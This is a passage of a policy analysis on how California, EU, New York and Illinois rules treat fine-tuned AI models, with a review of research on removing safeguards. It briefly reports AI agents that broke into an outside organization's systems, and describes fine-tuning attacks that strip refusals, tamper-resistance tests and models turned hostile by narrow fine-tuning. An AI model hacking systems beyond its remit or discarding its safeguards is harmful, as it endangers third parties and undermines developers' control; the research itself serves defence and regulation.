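or 3 percent of the threshold. The Chamber's coalition had cited DeepSeek as a reason not to base duties on a company's revenue. But removing the revenue test wouldn't have brought R1 under the law, because the model is too small. Anyone may fine-tune such a model for a harmful purpose without SB 53 applying to either the fine-tuner or the original release.

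The incident rules drew more attention in summer 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into an outside organization's systems. Mission Local reported that SB 53 didn't cover that breach or similar ones involving Anthropic's and Meta's models. A spokesperson for Newsom replied that the law "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs."

KQED explained that most incidents are reportable only if they kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. It also said that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion applies only to the category for deceptive models, and only if the evaluation was designed to elicit deception. The exclusion might not apply if OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability, but the incident would be reportable in that category only if the agents had also deceived OpenAI in a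 way that showed a greater catastrophic risk. The same requirements apply to modified models, so if someone fine-tuned a frontier model and used it to steal data from a hundred companies without injuring anyone, the original developer would probably have nothing to report.

California has started to restore some of the outside scrutiny that legislators removed from SB 53. In September 2026, Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent audits of AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of auditors, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

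The federal government could still override the law. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, but a court or Congress could block SB 53. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. In his signing message, quoted by Wilson Sonsini, Newsom asked the legislature to align SB 53 with any national standards that "maintain or exceed" its protections.

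The Department of Technology must make its first recommendations on SB 53's definitions by January 1, 2027. It has to consider whether companies can tell before training that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can check. Both considerations favor a clear rule for fine-tuners, but a rule based on the model's total computing power would be hard to apply when the original developer hasn't disclosed how much it used. Varona (2026) reported in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* on November 18, 2026 that California had recommended going beyond disclosure, with legislation on safety and security standards, continuing oversight of developers and the state's response to emergencies.

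## Where the European Union, New York and Illinois draw the line

SB 53 has no rule for when a modified model becomes someone else's responsibility, but the European Union does. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, gives duties to the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, meaning whoever develops the model and places it on the EU market. The Act recognizes that people may fine-tune a model into a new one, but it doesn't specify when doing so makes them providers. That rule comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), published on July 18, two weeks before the duties began to apply.

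### One-third of the original compute

Under the guidelines, someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. "Systemic risk" is the Act's term for large-scale dangers specific to the most advanced models. The Commission's indicator of a significant change is whether the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

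The European Commission calls this criterion "indicative," so it could make an exception in an unusual case. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will follow them when it enforces the Act. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission says it expects modifiers to become providers only in "exceptional circumstances."

The Commission chose a fraction over a fixed number because the same training data takes more compute to process on a larger model. By the usual rule of thumb, if the original has $N$ weights and learned from $D$ tokens, and the modifier trains it on another $D'$ tokens, the criterion is

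$$\frac{6ND'}{6ND} = \frac{D'}{D} > \frac{1}{3}.$$

The modifier therefore becomes a provider after using a third as much data as the first developer, whatever the model's size. Someone modifying a larger model would reach a fixed threshold like SB 1047's with less data.

This argument shows only that the threshold should rise with the number of weights, but the Commission's threshold also rises with the amount of original training data. If two models are the same size but one was trained on 5 trillion tokens and the other on 15 trillion, adding 2 trillion tokens makes the modifier a provider only in the first case, although the added training is identical. The Commission could reply that a model is harder to change the more it has already learned, but the guidelines don't make that argument.

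A modifier may not know how much compute the original took. SB 1047's June 2024 draft would have made first developers disclose enough to settle the question. The Commission instead supplies substitute thresholds for modifiers who don't know the figure and can't estimate it:

- **If the original has systemic risk**, the threshold is a third of $10^{25}$ FLOP, or about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$. The Act presumes systemic risk above $10^{25}$.
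- **If it is any other general-purpose model**, the threshold is a third of $10^{23}$ FLOP, or about $3.3 \times 10^{22}$. The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose above $10^{23}$ if it can generate language, or images or video from text.

#### Duties for the modification, or for everything

For an ordinary general-purpose model, the new provider's main duties cover only what it changed. It must document the modification, adopt a copyright policy for the data it added and publish a summary of that data. If it releases the modified model under a free and open-source license, it is exempt from the documentation duty but not the other two.

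These duties can begin at a fairly low level of compute. The eight-billion-weight model discussed earlier took $7.2 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP to train, so the threshold for modifying it is $2.4 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. That much compute costs $240,000 at SB 1047's implied price of $100 million per $10^{26}$ FLOP. SB 1047 would have covered neither the model nor the modifier, but its duties were much heavier than a copyright policy and some documentation.

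If the original model has systemic risk, the modifier takes on all the duties for such models. It must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The FAQ's answer on modification mentions only the lighter duties. The Commission justifies the heavier duties by saying that the original provider "cannot reasonably foresee" how such a large modification will change the risk. SB 1047's open-source critics had made the same argument.

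Under the guidelines, a smaller modification doesn't create a new provider, so a hobbyist who removes a model's refusals for $300 has none of these duties. The original provider of a model with systemic risk must keep assessing that risk for as long as the model is available. Because the Act defines systemic risk to include reasonably foreseeable harm, the assessment should arguably cover cheap removal of refusals, but the guidelines don't state this explicitly. They also don't apply to EU liability law.

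Further training by the original provider never creates a new model, however much compute it takes. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), the final text made explicit that the one-third criterion applies only to other companies. For fine-tuning services, the Commission considers control of the weights an important factor in deciding who modified the model. This suggests that the company running the service is the modifier, whereas SB 1047 left the question open.

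The EU rules have a gap similar to those in California's bills. Suppose a company publishes a model trained with $9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, just below the level for systemic risk, and another company adds $2 \times 10^{24}$. The total of $1.1 \times 10^{25}$ is above that level, but the second company used only 22 percent as much compute as the first. The first company never trained a model above the level, and the second isn't a provider unless the Commission departs from its criterion.

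Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

### One fine-tune under three rules

Suppose a company takes a published model trained with $10^{26}$ FLOP and fine-tunes it with another $2.8 \times 10^{25}$, or 28 percent of the original compute.

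| Rule | Threshold for this model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, June 5, 2024: more than 25 percent | $2.5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP | Above the threshold; no longer a derivative of the first developer's model |
| SB 1047, July 3, 2024: a fixed amount | $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP | Below the threshold; still a derivative, and the first developer's duties apply |
| European Commission: more than one-third | $3.3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP | Below the threshold; the fine-tuner doesn't become a provider |

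The result is the same under SB 1047's final text as under the July text, because the run costs about $28 million, which meets the cost threshold, but uses too little compute. Whether SB 1047's compute threshold is higher than the European one depends on how much compute was used to train the original model. If the original model and the fine-tuning run each used ten times as much compute, the fine-tuner would pass both of SB 1047's thresholds but still fall short of the European one.

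The European result also depends on whether the fine-tuner knows or can estimate the first developer's training compute. If it can do neither, the substitute threshold of $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ would apply. The fine-tuner would have used more than eight times that amount, so it would have the full duties for a model with systemic risk. For models this large, a first developer that keeps its training compute secret can therefore shift duties onto the companies that build on its work.

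Even an estimate might not show whether the fine-tuner crossed the threshold, because the Commission accepts estimates that a provider believes are accurate to within 30 percent. If the original model had really taken $8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP to train, which is within that margin, the threshold would be $2.7 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP and the fine-tuner would have crossed it.

### New York drops distillation and adds fine-tuning

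New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, originally had a rule for distilled models but none for fine-tuned ones. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the bill the legislature passed in June 2025 defined a frontier model as either a model trained with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP at a compute cost above $100 million, or a model distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost above $5 million.

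New York's distillation rule covered fewer companies than the $5 million figure suggests, because the bill applied only to "large developers," which had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for such models. A startup that spent $6 million distilling someone else's frontier model would have made a frontier model without becoming a large developer. The rule mattered more for a company that trained a $200 million model, kept it private and released only a smaller version distilled from it. The New York bill would have treated that smaller version as a frontier model, while SB 53 doesn't require a transparency report for it.

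The bill became law on December 19, 2025, according to AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments on March 27, 2026, and the final version takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amendments removed the cost test and the distillation rule and copied California's definition almost word for word.

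New York now counts the compute used for fine-tuning together with the compute used for a model's original training. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* quotes the same phrase whose meaning is uncertain in SB 53, about modifications "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model." The fine-tuner in the worked example would face the same uncertainty in New York, because it passes the threshold only if the first developer's compute counts as its own. New York's courts would have similar reasons to California's for preferring the reading that excludes the fine-tuner.

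New York exempts accredited colleges and universities when they do academic research, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, so a university lab that fine-tunes a frontier model for research is exempt on either reading.

The European Commission doesn't count the compute used to train the "teacher" model in distillation either. For a model with systemic risk, it does count the compute used to generate non-public training data, including data the developer later discards. Generating this data usually takes a small fraction of the compute used to train the teacher.

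### Illinois writes a rule and deletes it two days later

Illinois came closest to settling by statute who is responsible for a fine-tuned model, the question SB 1047 had raised. On May 19, 2026, Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed a new text for SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) provided that the person who originally trained a frontier model was not the "frontier developer" of a modified version created by an unaffiliated person. The person who created the modified version would be its frontier developer only if they met the definition's requirements for that version. Trade associations had asked California for similar protection in SB 53 but hadn't gotten it.

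Edly-Allen removed both sentences on May 21 with another *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which gives no reason. Poor drafting may have been part of it. The first sentence didn't limit the exclusion to the modified version, so read literally, it would have stopped a company from being a frontier developer altogether, even for its own original model, as soon as a stranger posted a modified copy. The clause could also have left a cheaply modified copy with no responsible developer. But Edly-Allen could have fixed the first problem with a few words, so she may have had other reasons, such as keeping the bill close to the laws in California and New York.

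A company defending itself in Illinois can't rely on the deleted clause, and its opponents might argue that legislators considered the protection and rejected it. That argument is fairly weak, because legislators also delete language they think is unnecessary. As in California, the definition of deployment already gives first developers much of the same protection.

The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315 Engrossed* has no replacement for the clause. It uses California's rule for adding up compute, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the signed act's compute test in the same terms. The act became law in July 2026 and takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

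Illinois differs more in how it checks compliance. Unlike California and New York, it requires large frontier developers to have yearly independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. If a company promises in its safety framework to test its models after fine-tuning away their refusals, an auditor can check whether it did, but the act doesn't require the company to make that promise.

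### Why regulators still count compute

Compute measures the amount of training added to a model but doesn't show its purpose. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) objects that a compute threshold misses modifications that take little compute but can still raise risk, such as fine-tuning to remove safeguards. It also argues that any particular threshold is somewhat arbitrary and easy to get around, since a company can stop training just below it.

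Some ways of making a model more capable involve little or no training. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that current laws attach no duties to inference, the computing a model does when someone uses it. A person who downloads a model and lets it work a hundred times longer on each question may get much better answers without adding any FLOPs to the training total.

The Commission concedes that compute is "an imperfect proxy" but prefers it because a company can estimate it fairly easily and because one number reflects both model size and the amount of data. Many small companies have to work out whether they are providers, so the Commission wanted a test they could apply cheaply. It expects few modifications to reach the threshold now but more as fine-tuning runs grow, and it may later change its approach or use benchmarks.

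These reasons support the copyright duties well, because a large modification usually involves a lot of new data, but they are weaker for systemic risk. Adding a third of the original compute plausibly changes a model significantly, but that doesn't mean adding a millionth leaves it much the same. The better defense of a compute threshold is that it roughly separates the modifications a first developer can test in advance from those it can't, without anyone having to measure danger. This defense works only if the first developer must prepare for modifications that use little compute, which neither the guidelines nor the state laws expressly require.

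The alternative is to measure how much the model's behavior changed. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, worked out how to do this in a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, which doesn't represent the Commission's position. They would score the original and the modified model on several broad abilities and add up the differences:

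$$d = \sum_i \left| C_{\text{original},i} - C_{\text{modified},i} \right|,$$

where $C_i$ is a model's score on ability $i$. If $d$ exceeded a set limit, the modified model would count as new. Regulators could also apply this to a model that five companies had fine-tuned in turn, by comparing the last version with the first. If every company pushed the scores in the same direction, the total would equal the sum of the five separate changes, so small steps would not escape notice.

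Pacchiardi and colleagues left policymakers to set the limit, because they saw no objective point at which an altered model becomes a different one. They also knew of no technique for predicting how far a given amount of fine-tuning could change a model's behavior, and doubted that anyone would develop one soon. Their method therefore has the same drawback as a threshold based on risk tests, since a fine-tuner would learn whether the law applied only after fine-tuning the model.

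Their preferred measure also handles the $300 fine-tune poorly. Removing a model's refusals may leave its abilities almost unchanged, so $d$ would be close to zero even though the model now answers requests it used to refuse. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognized that a model's tendencies, and so its risk, can change while its abilities stay the same. They suggested scoring tendencies as well, but left that for future work.

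## Experiments on whether safeguards survive fine-tuning

Researchers have repeatedly shown that small amounts of fine-tuning can remove the refusals a developer has trained into a model. The dispute over SB 1047 also depended on two less settled factual questions: whether the original developer can predict what other people's fine-tuning will do to its model, and whether it can build in protections that survive fine-tuning. Most of the informative experiments on both questions came after the legislature had voted.

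### Three kinds of change

Fine-tuning can make a model more dangerous by removing a refusal, by bringing out knowledge it has but doesn't normally show, or by teaching it something new. Which of these happens affects how much of the danger came from the first developer.

| Change | First developer's contribution | Fine-tuner's contribution | Can the first developer test for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
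| Removing a refusal | The knowledge and the ability to use it | Willingness to answer | Yes, cheaply |
| Bringing out hidden knowledge | The knowledge, perhaps without realizing it | Access to the knowledge | Partly; failing to find it doesn't prove it is absent |
| Teaching something new | General skill in language and reasoning | The dangerous knowledge | Only with the data it thinks to try |

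Under SB 1047's final text, the original developer's argument that it had not caused the harm would have been weakest if the fine-tuner had only removed the model's refusals, and strongest if the fine-tuner had supplied the dangerous knowledge.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, describes Jain and colleagues' argument that safety fine-tuning often acts as a "wrapper" around abilities the model still has. That would explain why refusals are easy to remove.

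Hidden knowledge is hard to tell from new knowledge, since in both cases the original model fails a test that the fine-tuned copy passes. Qi, Wei and colleagues suggest a way to distinguish them in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). If fine-tuning a model on data that contains nothing about a subject restores its knowledge of that subject, the knowledge was still in the weights. A court could use the same reasoning to decide who supplied a dangerous ability, although the answer is less clear when the fine-tuner's data contains some relevant material, as it often will.

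### What the tests measure

None of these experiments measures a real catastrophe. Several use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions test expert knowledge that is close to weapons work but not dangerous in itself. Each has four possible answers, so guessing gives a score of about 25 percent.

A high score doesn't show that a model could help somebody make a weapon, which also takes materials, equipment and practical skill. A model with a low score may still have the knowledge being tested. The questions are also flawed. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always picking the longest answer scored 46 percent on the biology questions.

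The models are small, too. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, which by the usual rule of thumb takes

$$6 \times (6.9 \times 10^{9}) \times (5.5 \times 10^{11}) \approx 2.3 \times 10^{22} \text{ FLOP},$$

or about one part in 4,400 of SB 1047's threshold. A safeguard might work better or worse on a covered model, and these experiments can't settle which.

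### Safeguards added after training

In August 2024, the month the legislature passed SB 1047, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, including Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, published a method for making safeguards harder to remove. Their paper, *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, also gave a legal reason for the work, arguing that developers might violate their existing duty of reasonable care if criminals can easily customize their models to cause critical harm.

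Their method, TAR, starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, such as training that scrambles its internal representation of dangerous subjects. A program then simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model to undo the safeguard, measures how well the attack worked, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would work less well. It repeats this hundreds of times with different simulated attacks. In simplified form, the program looks for weights $\theta$ that minimize

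$$\lambda_1 \, \mathbb{E}\left[L_{\text{attack}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\right] + \lambda_2 \, L_{\text{ordinary}}(\theta).$$

The first term is the average success of the simulated attacks, and the second is the damage to the model's ordinary abilities. The two $\lambda$s set how much each term counts. The second term is necessary because replacing any model's weights with random numbers would make it safe but useless.

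Tamirisa and colleagues applied TAR to Llama 3 8B, a Meta model with eight billion weights, and then attacked the modified model in up to 26 ways. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly. The last column covers general knowledge outside the restricted subject.

| Subject | No safeguard | TAR, before attack | TAR, average after attack | General knowledge, without and with TAR |
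|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 67.3 → 54.7 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 68.2 → 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 68.2 → 60.7 |

An earlier method, RMU, had lowered the biology score to 31.2 percent, but fine-tuning attacks raised it to 64.9 percent. TAR therefore looked like a large improvement, though it lowered the model's general knowledge score by about ten percentage points. TAR did less to protect the model's refusals of harmful requests. After fine-tuning attacks, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 64 percent of the time with TAR and 73 percent without it.

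Tamirisa and colleagues assumed that an attacker wouldn't spend a significant fraction of the original training compute, because someone with that much compute could train their own model without safeguards. Foster's marginal test would excuse the first developer if the attacker could do this.

#### Running the same attacks again

Qi and colleagues then repeated three of the biology attacks on the model that Tamirisa and colleagues released. They used the original code but ran each attack five times, with different random choices during fine-tuning. The published results fell within the range of these runs. But the best run of each attack brought the biology score above 60 percent, close to the unprotected model's score. The TAR paper gives the average of three runs of each attack, which can hide a single success.

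An average is the wrong measure for a published model, because an attacker can try many times and keep the best result. If each attempt has a probability $p$ of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

Even if a safeguard stops 80 percent of attempts, somebody who tries ten times on a downloaded copy has an 89 percent chance of getting past it.

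The protected model also failed Qi and colleagues' test for hidden knowledge. When they fine-tuned it on data that should have contained nothing about the restricted subject, it regained much of its score on the biology questions. An earlier version had scored above 45 percent without any fine-tuning when they changed the format of the questions. Tamirisa and colleagues' updated version no longer had that weakness, but it was less likely to answer harmless biology questions. Qi and colleagues found similar problems with another safeguard, RepNoise.

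Qi and colleagues recommended that developers say exactly what a safeguard can withstand, as manufacturers of safes do when they certify that a safe will resist an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. They didn't conclude that such protections are worthless. Tamirisa and colleagues' claims about TAR became more modest. Qi and colleagues quote a claim that it resisted 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, while a later version of the TAR paper claims that it resisted hundreds of steps.

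A larger comparison, *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reached much the same result. It tested 21 open-weight models, five of them with added defenses, against nine kinds of tampering, and searched for the most effective version of each attack on each model. It scored answers from 0 to 1 by how fully and convincingly the model complied with harmful requests. An attack counted only if the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a general knowledge test, because a compliant model that has lost much of its ability is of little use to a criminal.

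Every model had a worst-case score above 0.74. TAR lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, but the protected model answered only about 18 percent of the general knowledge questions correctly, compared with 45 percent for the unprotected one. Most of that drop came from wrong answers, but some came from answers in the wrong format. Hossain and colleagues themselves applied seven defenses to three models, and none withstood the full range of attacks while keeping the model useful. Most of the models had eight billion weights or fewer, but two larger ones, with 32 and 70 billion, were about as vulnerable.

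The defenses did better against weaker attacks. When carefully adjusted, one called Booster cut the score after a weakened attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model, but only to 0.41 on another. Such a safeguard might stop a careless or poorly equipped attacker. Under SB 1047, it would be some evidence of reasonable care, but a developer could hardly rely on it to make an otherwise unreasonable release acceptable.

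### Changes that nobody intended

Hossain and colleagues also tested fine-tuning without an attacker. They fine-tuned models on harmless data, as a company might when adapting a model to its own business, and found that this too made the models more likely to comply with harmful requests. The models lost little of their general ability, so a company that tested only whether its new model worked for its intended use might not notice the weaker safeguards.

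Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can also change its behavior outside that task. Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that after they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user, it sometimes gave hostile or dangerous answers to questions unrelated to programming.

Because researchers have published these findings, a first developer can now foresee that honest customers will weaken its safeguards by accident, and it can test for this by fine-tuning its model on a few ordinary datasets. It can't foresee every odd side effect of every dataset. The fine-tuner is in a better position to find those, since it has the finished copy and could repeat the safety tests on it, but SB 1047 would not have required a small fine-tuner to do so.

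A safeguard that fails against attackers may still help when fine-tuning is harmless. CRL, one of the defenses Hossain and colleagues tested, made almost no difference against deliberate attacks on Llama 3 8B, but it lowered the average score after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If knowledge is hard to remove from a finished model, a developer might do better to keep it out from the start. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several models of the same design from scratch, varying mainly how much biology they filtered out of the training text.

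Their filter worked in two stages. A program first flagged documents with at least two terms from a list of words associated with biological threats and cleared the others, more than 90 percent. A small language model then classified the flagged documents to determine which to remove. The stricter version skipped the second stage and removed all flagged documents, about 8 percent of those in the main training set. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the compute used to train the model.

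The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests, but scored no better than chance on biology questions without answer choices. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned them on up to 305 million tokens of scientific text related to biological threats. The filtered models remained substantially more resistant than the unfiltered one, and withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the best protections added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated text quickly undid those other protections but didn't restore the missing knowledge, so by Qi and colleagues' test the knowledge was absent.

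The fine-tuner of a filtered model therefore has to supply the dangerous knowledge, and the first developer is responsible for a smaller share of any resulting harm. Only the first developer can take the precaution of filtering the original training data.

O'Brien and colleagues tested a narrow range of fine-tuning compared with the range SB 1047 covered. The 305 million tokens amount to about 0.06 percent of the original training data. The bill's limit for the smallest covered model was 30 percent of the original compute. For a model like theirs, that would mean 165 billion tokens, about 540 times as many as they tried. Their attacks took about 17 hours on two chips. They acknowledged that this isn't much fine-tuning, and that anyone who can do it can probably do more.

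They thought the data might be a bigger obstacle than the computing. Creating WMDP and its accompanying datasets had cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material would be harder to collect. None of that spending would have counted toward SB 1047's $10 million threshold.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from reading and using the answer in a scientific paper that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues found that another safeguard, circuit breaking, helped with this, but no combination of safeguards they tried withstood both fine-tuning and supplied documents. They noted that a person who can find the right document may not need the model much. That is less reassuring if the model can combine many documents that the person wouldn't understand.

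Filtering may work only for precise knowledge. Other researchers who removed toxic text from training data found that the resulting models were sometimes less resistant to misuse. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that a model can pick up a general tendency, such as rudeness or willingness to help with anything, from almost any text, while a fact about a virus appears in only a few documents.

#### Filtering at larger scale

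In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried removing individual words and phrases from training data instead of whole documents. They couldn't afford to train models large enough to have dangerous abilities, so they removed medical knowledge and tried to keep the rest of biology. Their models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights.

Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as the models grew. The largest filtered model predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. When they removed whole documents instead, the figure was about one-thirtieth. The filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. They also resisted fine-tuning about ten times better than models treated with a leading method for removing knowledge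 after training. Rathi and Radford could still teach the filtered models to refuse medical questions, which had been a worry because a model might need to know something about a subject to recognize what to refuse.

If the trend continues, filtering would work best on the large models that SB 1047 covered. But the largest model tested was far smaller than any covered model, and medicine is an imperfect substitute for weapons research.

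When OpenAI trained its open-weight gpt-oss models, it filtered out some hazardous material and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared the larger gpt-oss model with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without the same reduction. The two did about equally well on biology. This is consistent with the results of O'Brien and colleagues, who removed much more, but it means that a developer has to test a filtered model before claiming that filtering made it safe.

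### A developer fine-tunes its own model for harm

The same study provides the best evidence on prediction. Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. It didn't release the altered versions.

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good data and at least $1 million for computing, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. This attacker resembles the "sophisticated bad actors" with up to $10 million whom Brooks had said developers couldn't anticipate. The researchers first made a version of the model that almost never refused requests and kept its general abilities. They then trained it further in each field, using OpenAI's most effective techniques.

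In biology, the model improved substantially, mostly because it no longer refused and had learned to use a web browser better. On one set of questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered version scored above the human expert baseline of roughly 20 percent. A company that tested only the released model would not have learned from those questions what it could do.

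The altered model was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even though the researchers had created training data for this task. In this case, removing refusals was much easier than teaching the model a new skill.

Cybersecurity training made little difference. The original model had never refused the cybersecurity tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. It failed mainly because it managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up too soon, and further training on hacking exercises didn't fix these problems. In simulated computer networks, no version of the model completed an attack without hints.

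OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions that the company used the results to answer. The first was whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to reach OpenAI's "High" level of risk, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. An internal safety group concluded that even the altered model did not reach that level. In OpenAI's own biology tests, the altered model did slightly better than the company's o3 model on one and worse on the others, and OpenAI had already placed o3 below "High".

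OpenAI also asked whether releasing gpt-oss would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. It found that on most evaluations, another open model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss. This comparison is close to Foster's marginal test. Wallace and colleagues recognized that such a test can miss a gradual rise in risk over several releases, so they advised developers to consider the absolute level of risk as well.

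The study shows that a developer can test for more than whether refusals can be removed, but it doesn't establish the worst case, despite its title. Wallace and colleagues had fairly little training data, used simple tools and didn't try adding back the biology documents that had been filtered out. They also gave the other open models no harmful fine-tuning, so the comparison probably understated what those models could do. Their results are best read as a lower limit on what a determined attacker could achieve, and that limit may rise as techniques improve after release.

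OpenAI also had a conflict of interest, because it was evaluating its own model and wanted to publish it. SecureBio, a nonprofit, ran further biology tests with OpenAI and found that the altered model performed about as well as o3 on average, a slightly less favorable result than OpenAI's own. OpenAI still decided what counted as "High" and whether the model had reached it.

Such testing seems to have been unusual. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), published a month before the gpt-oss study, found no evidence in public documents that leading open-weight developers rigorously tested their models with the safeguards removed. It noted that Meta generally didn't report numerical estimates of dangerous abilities for its Llama models. In 2024, a company that tested only the released version could have argued that it took reasonable care under SB 1047 because its competitors did the same. After gpt-oss,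 that defense would have been harder to make, at least for a company with the money and staff to repeat OpenAI's tests.
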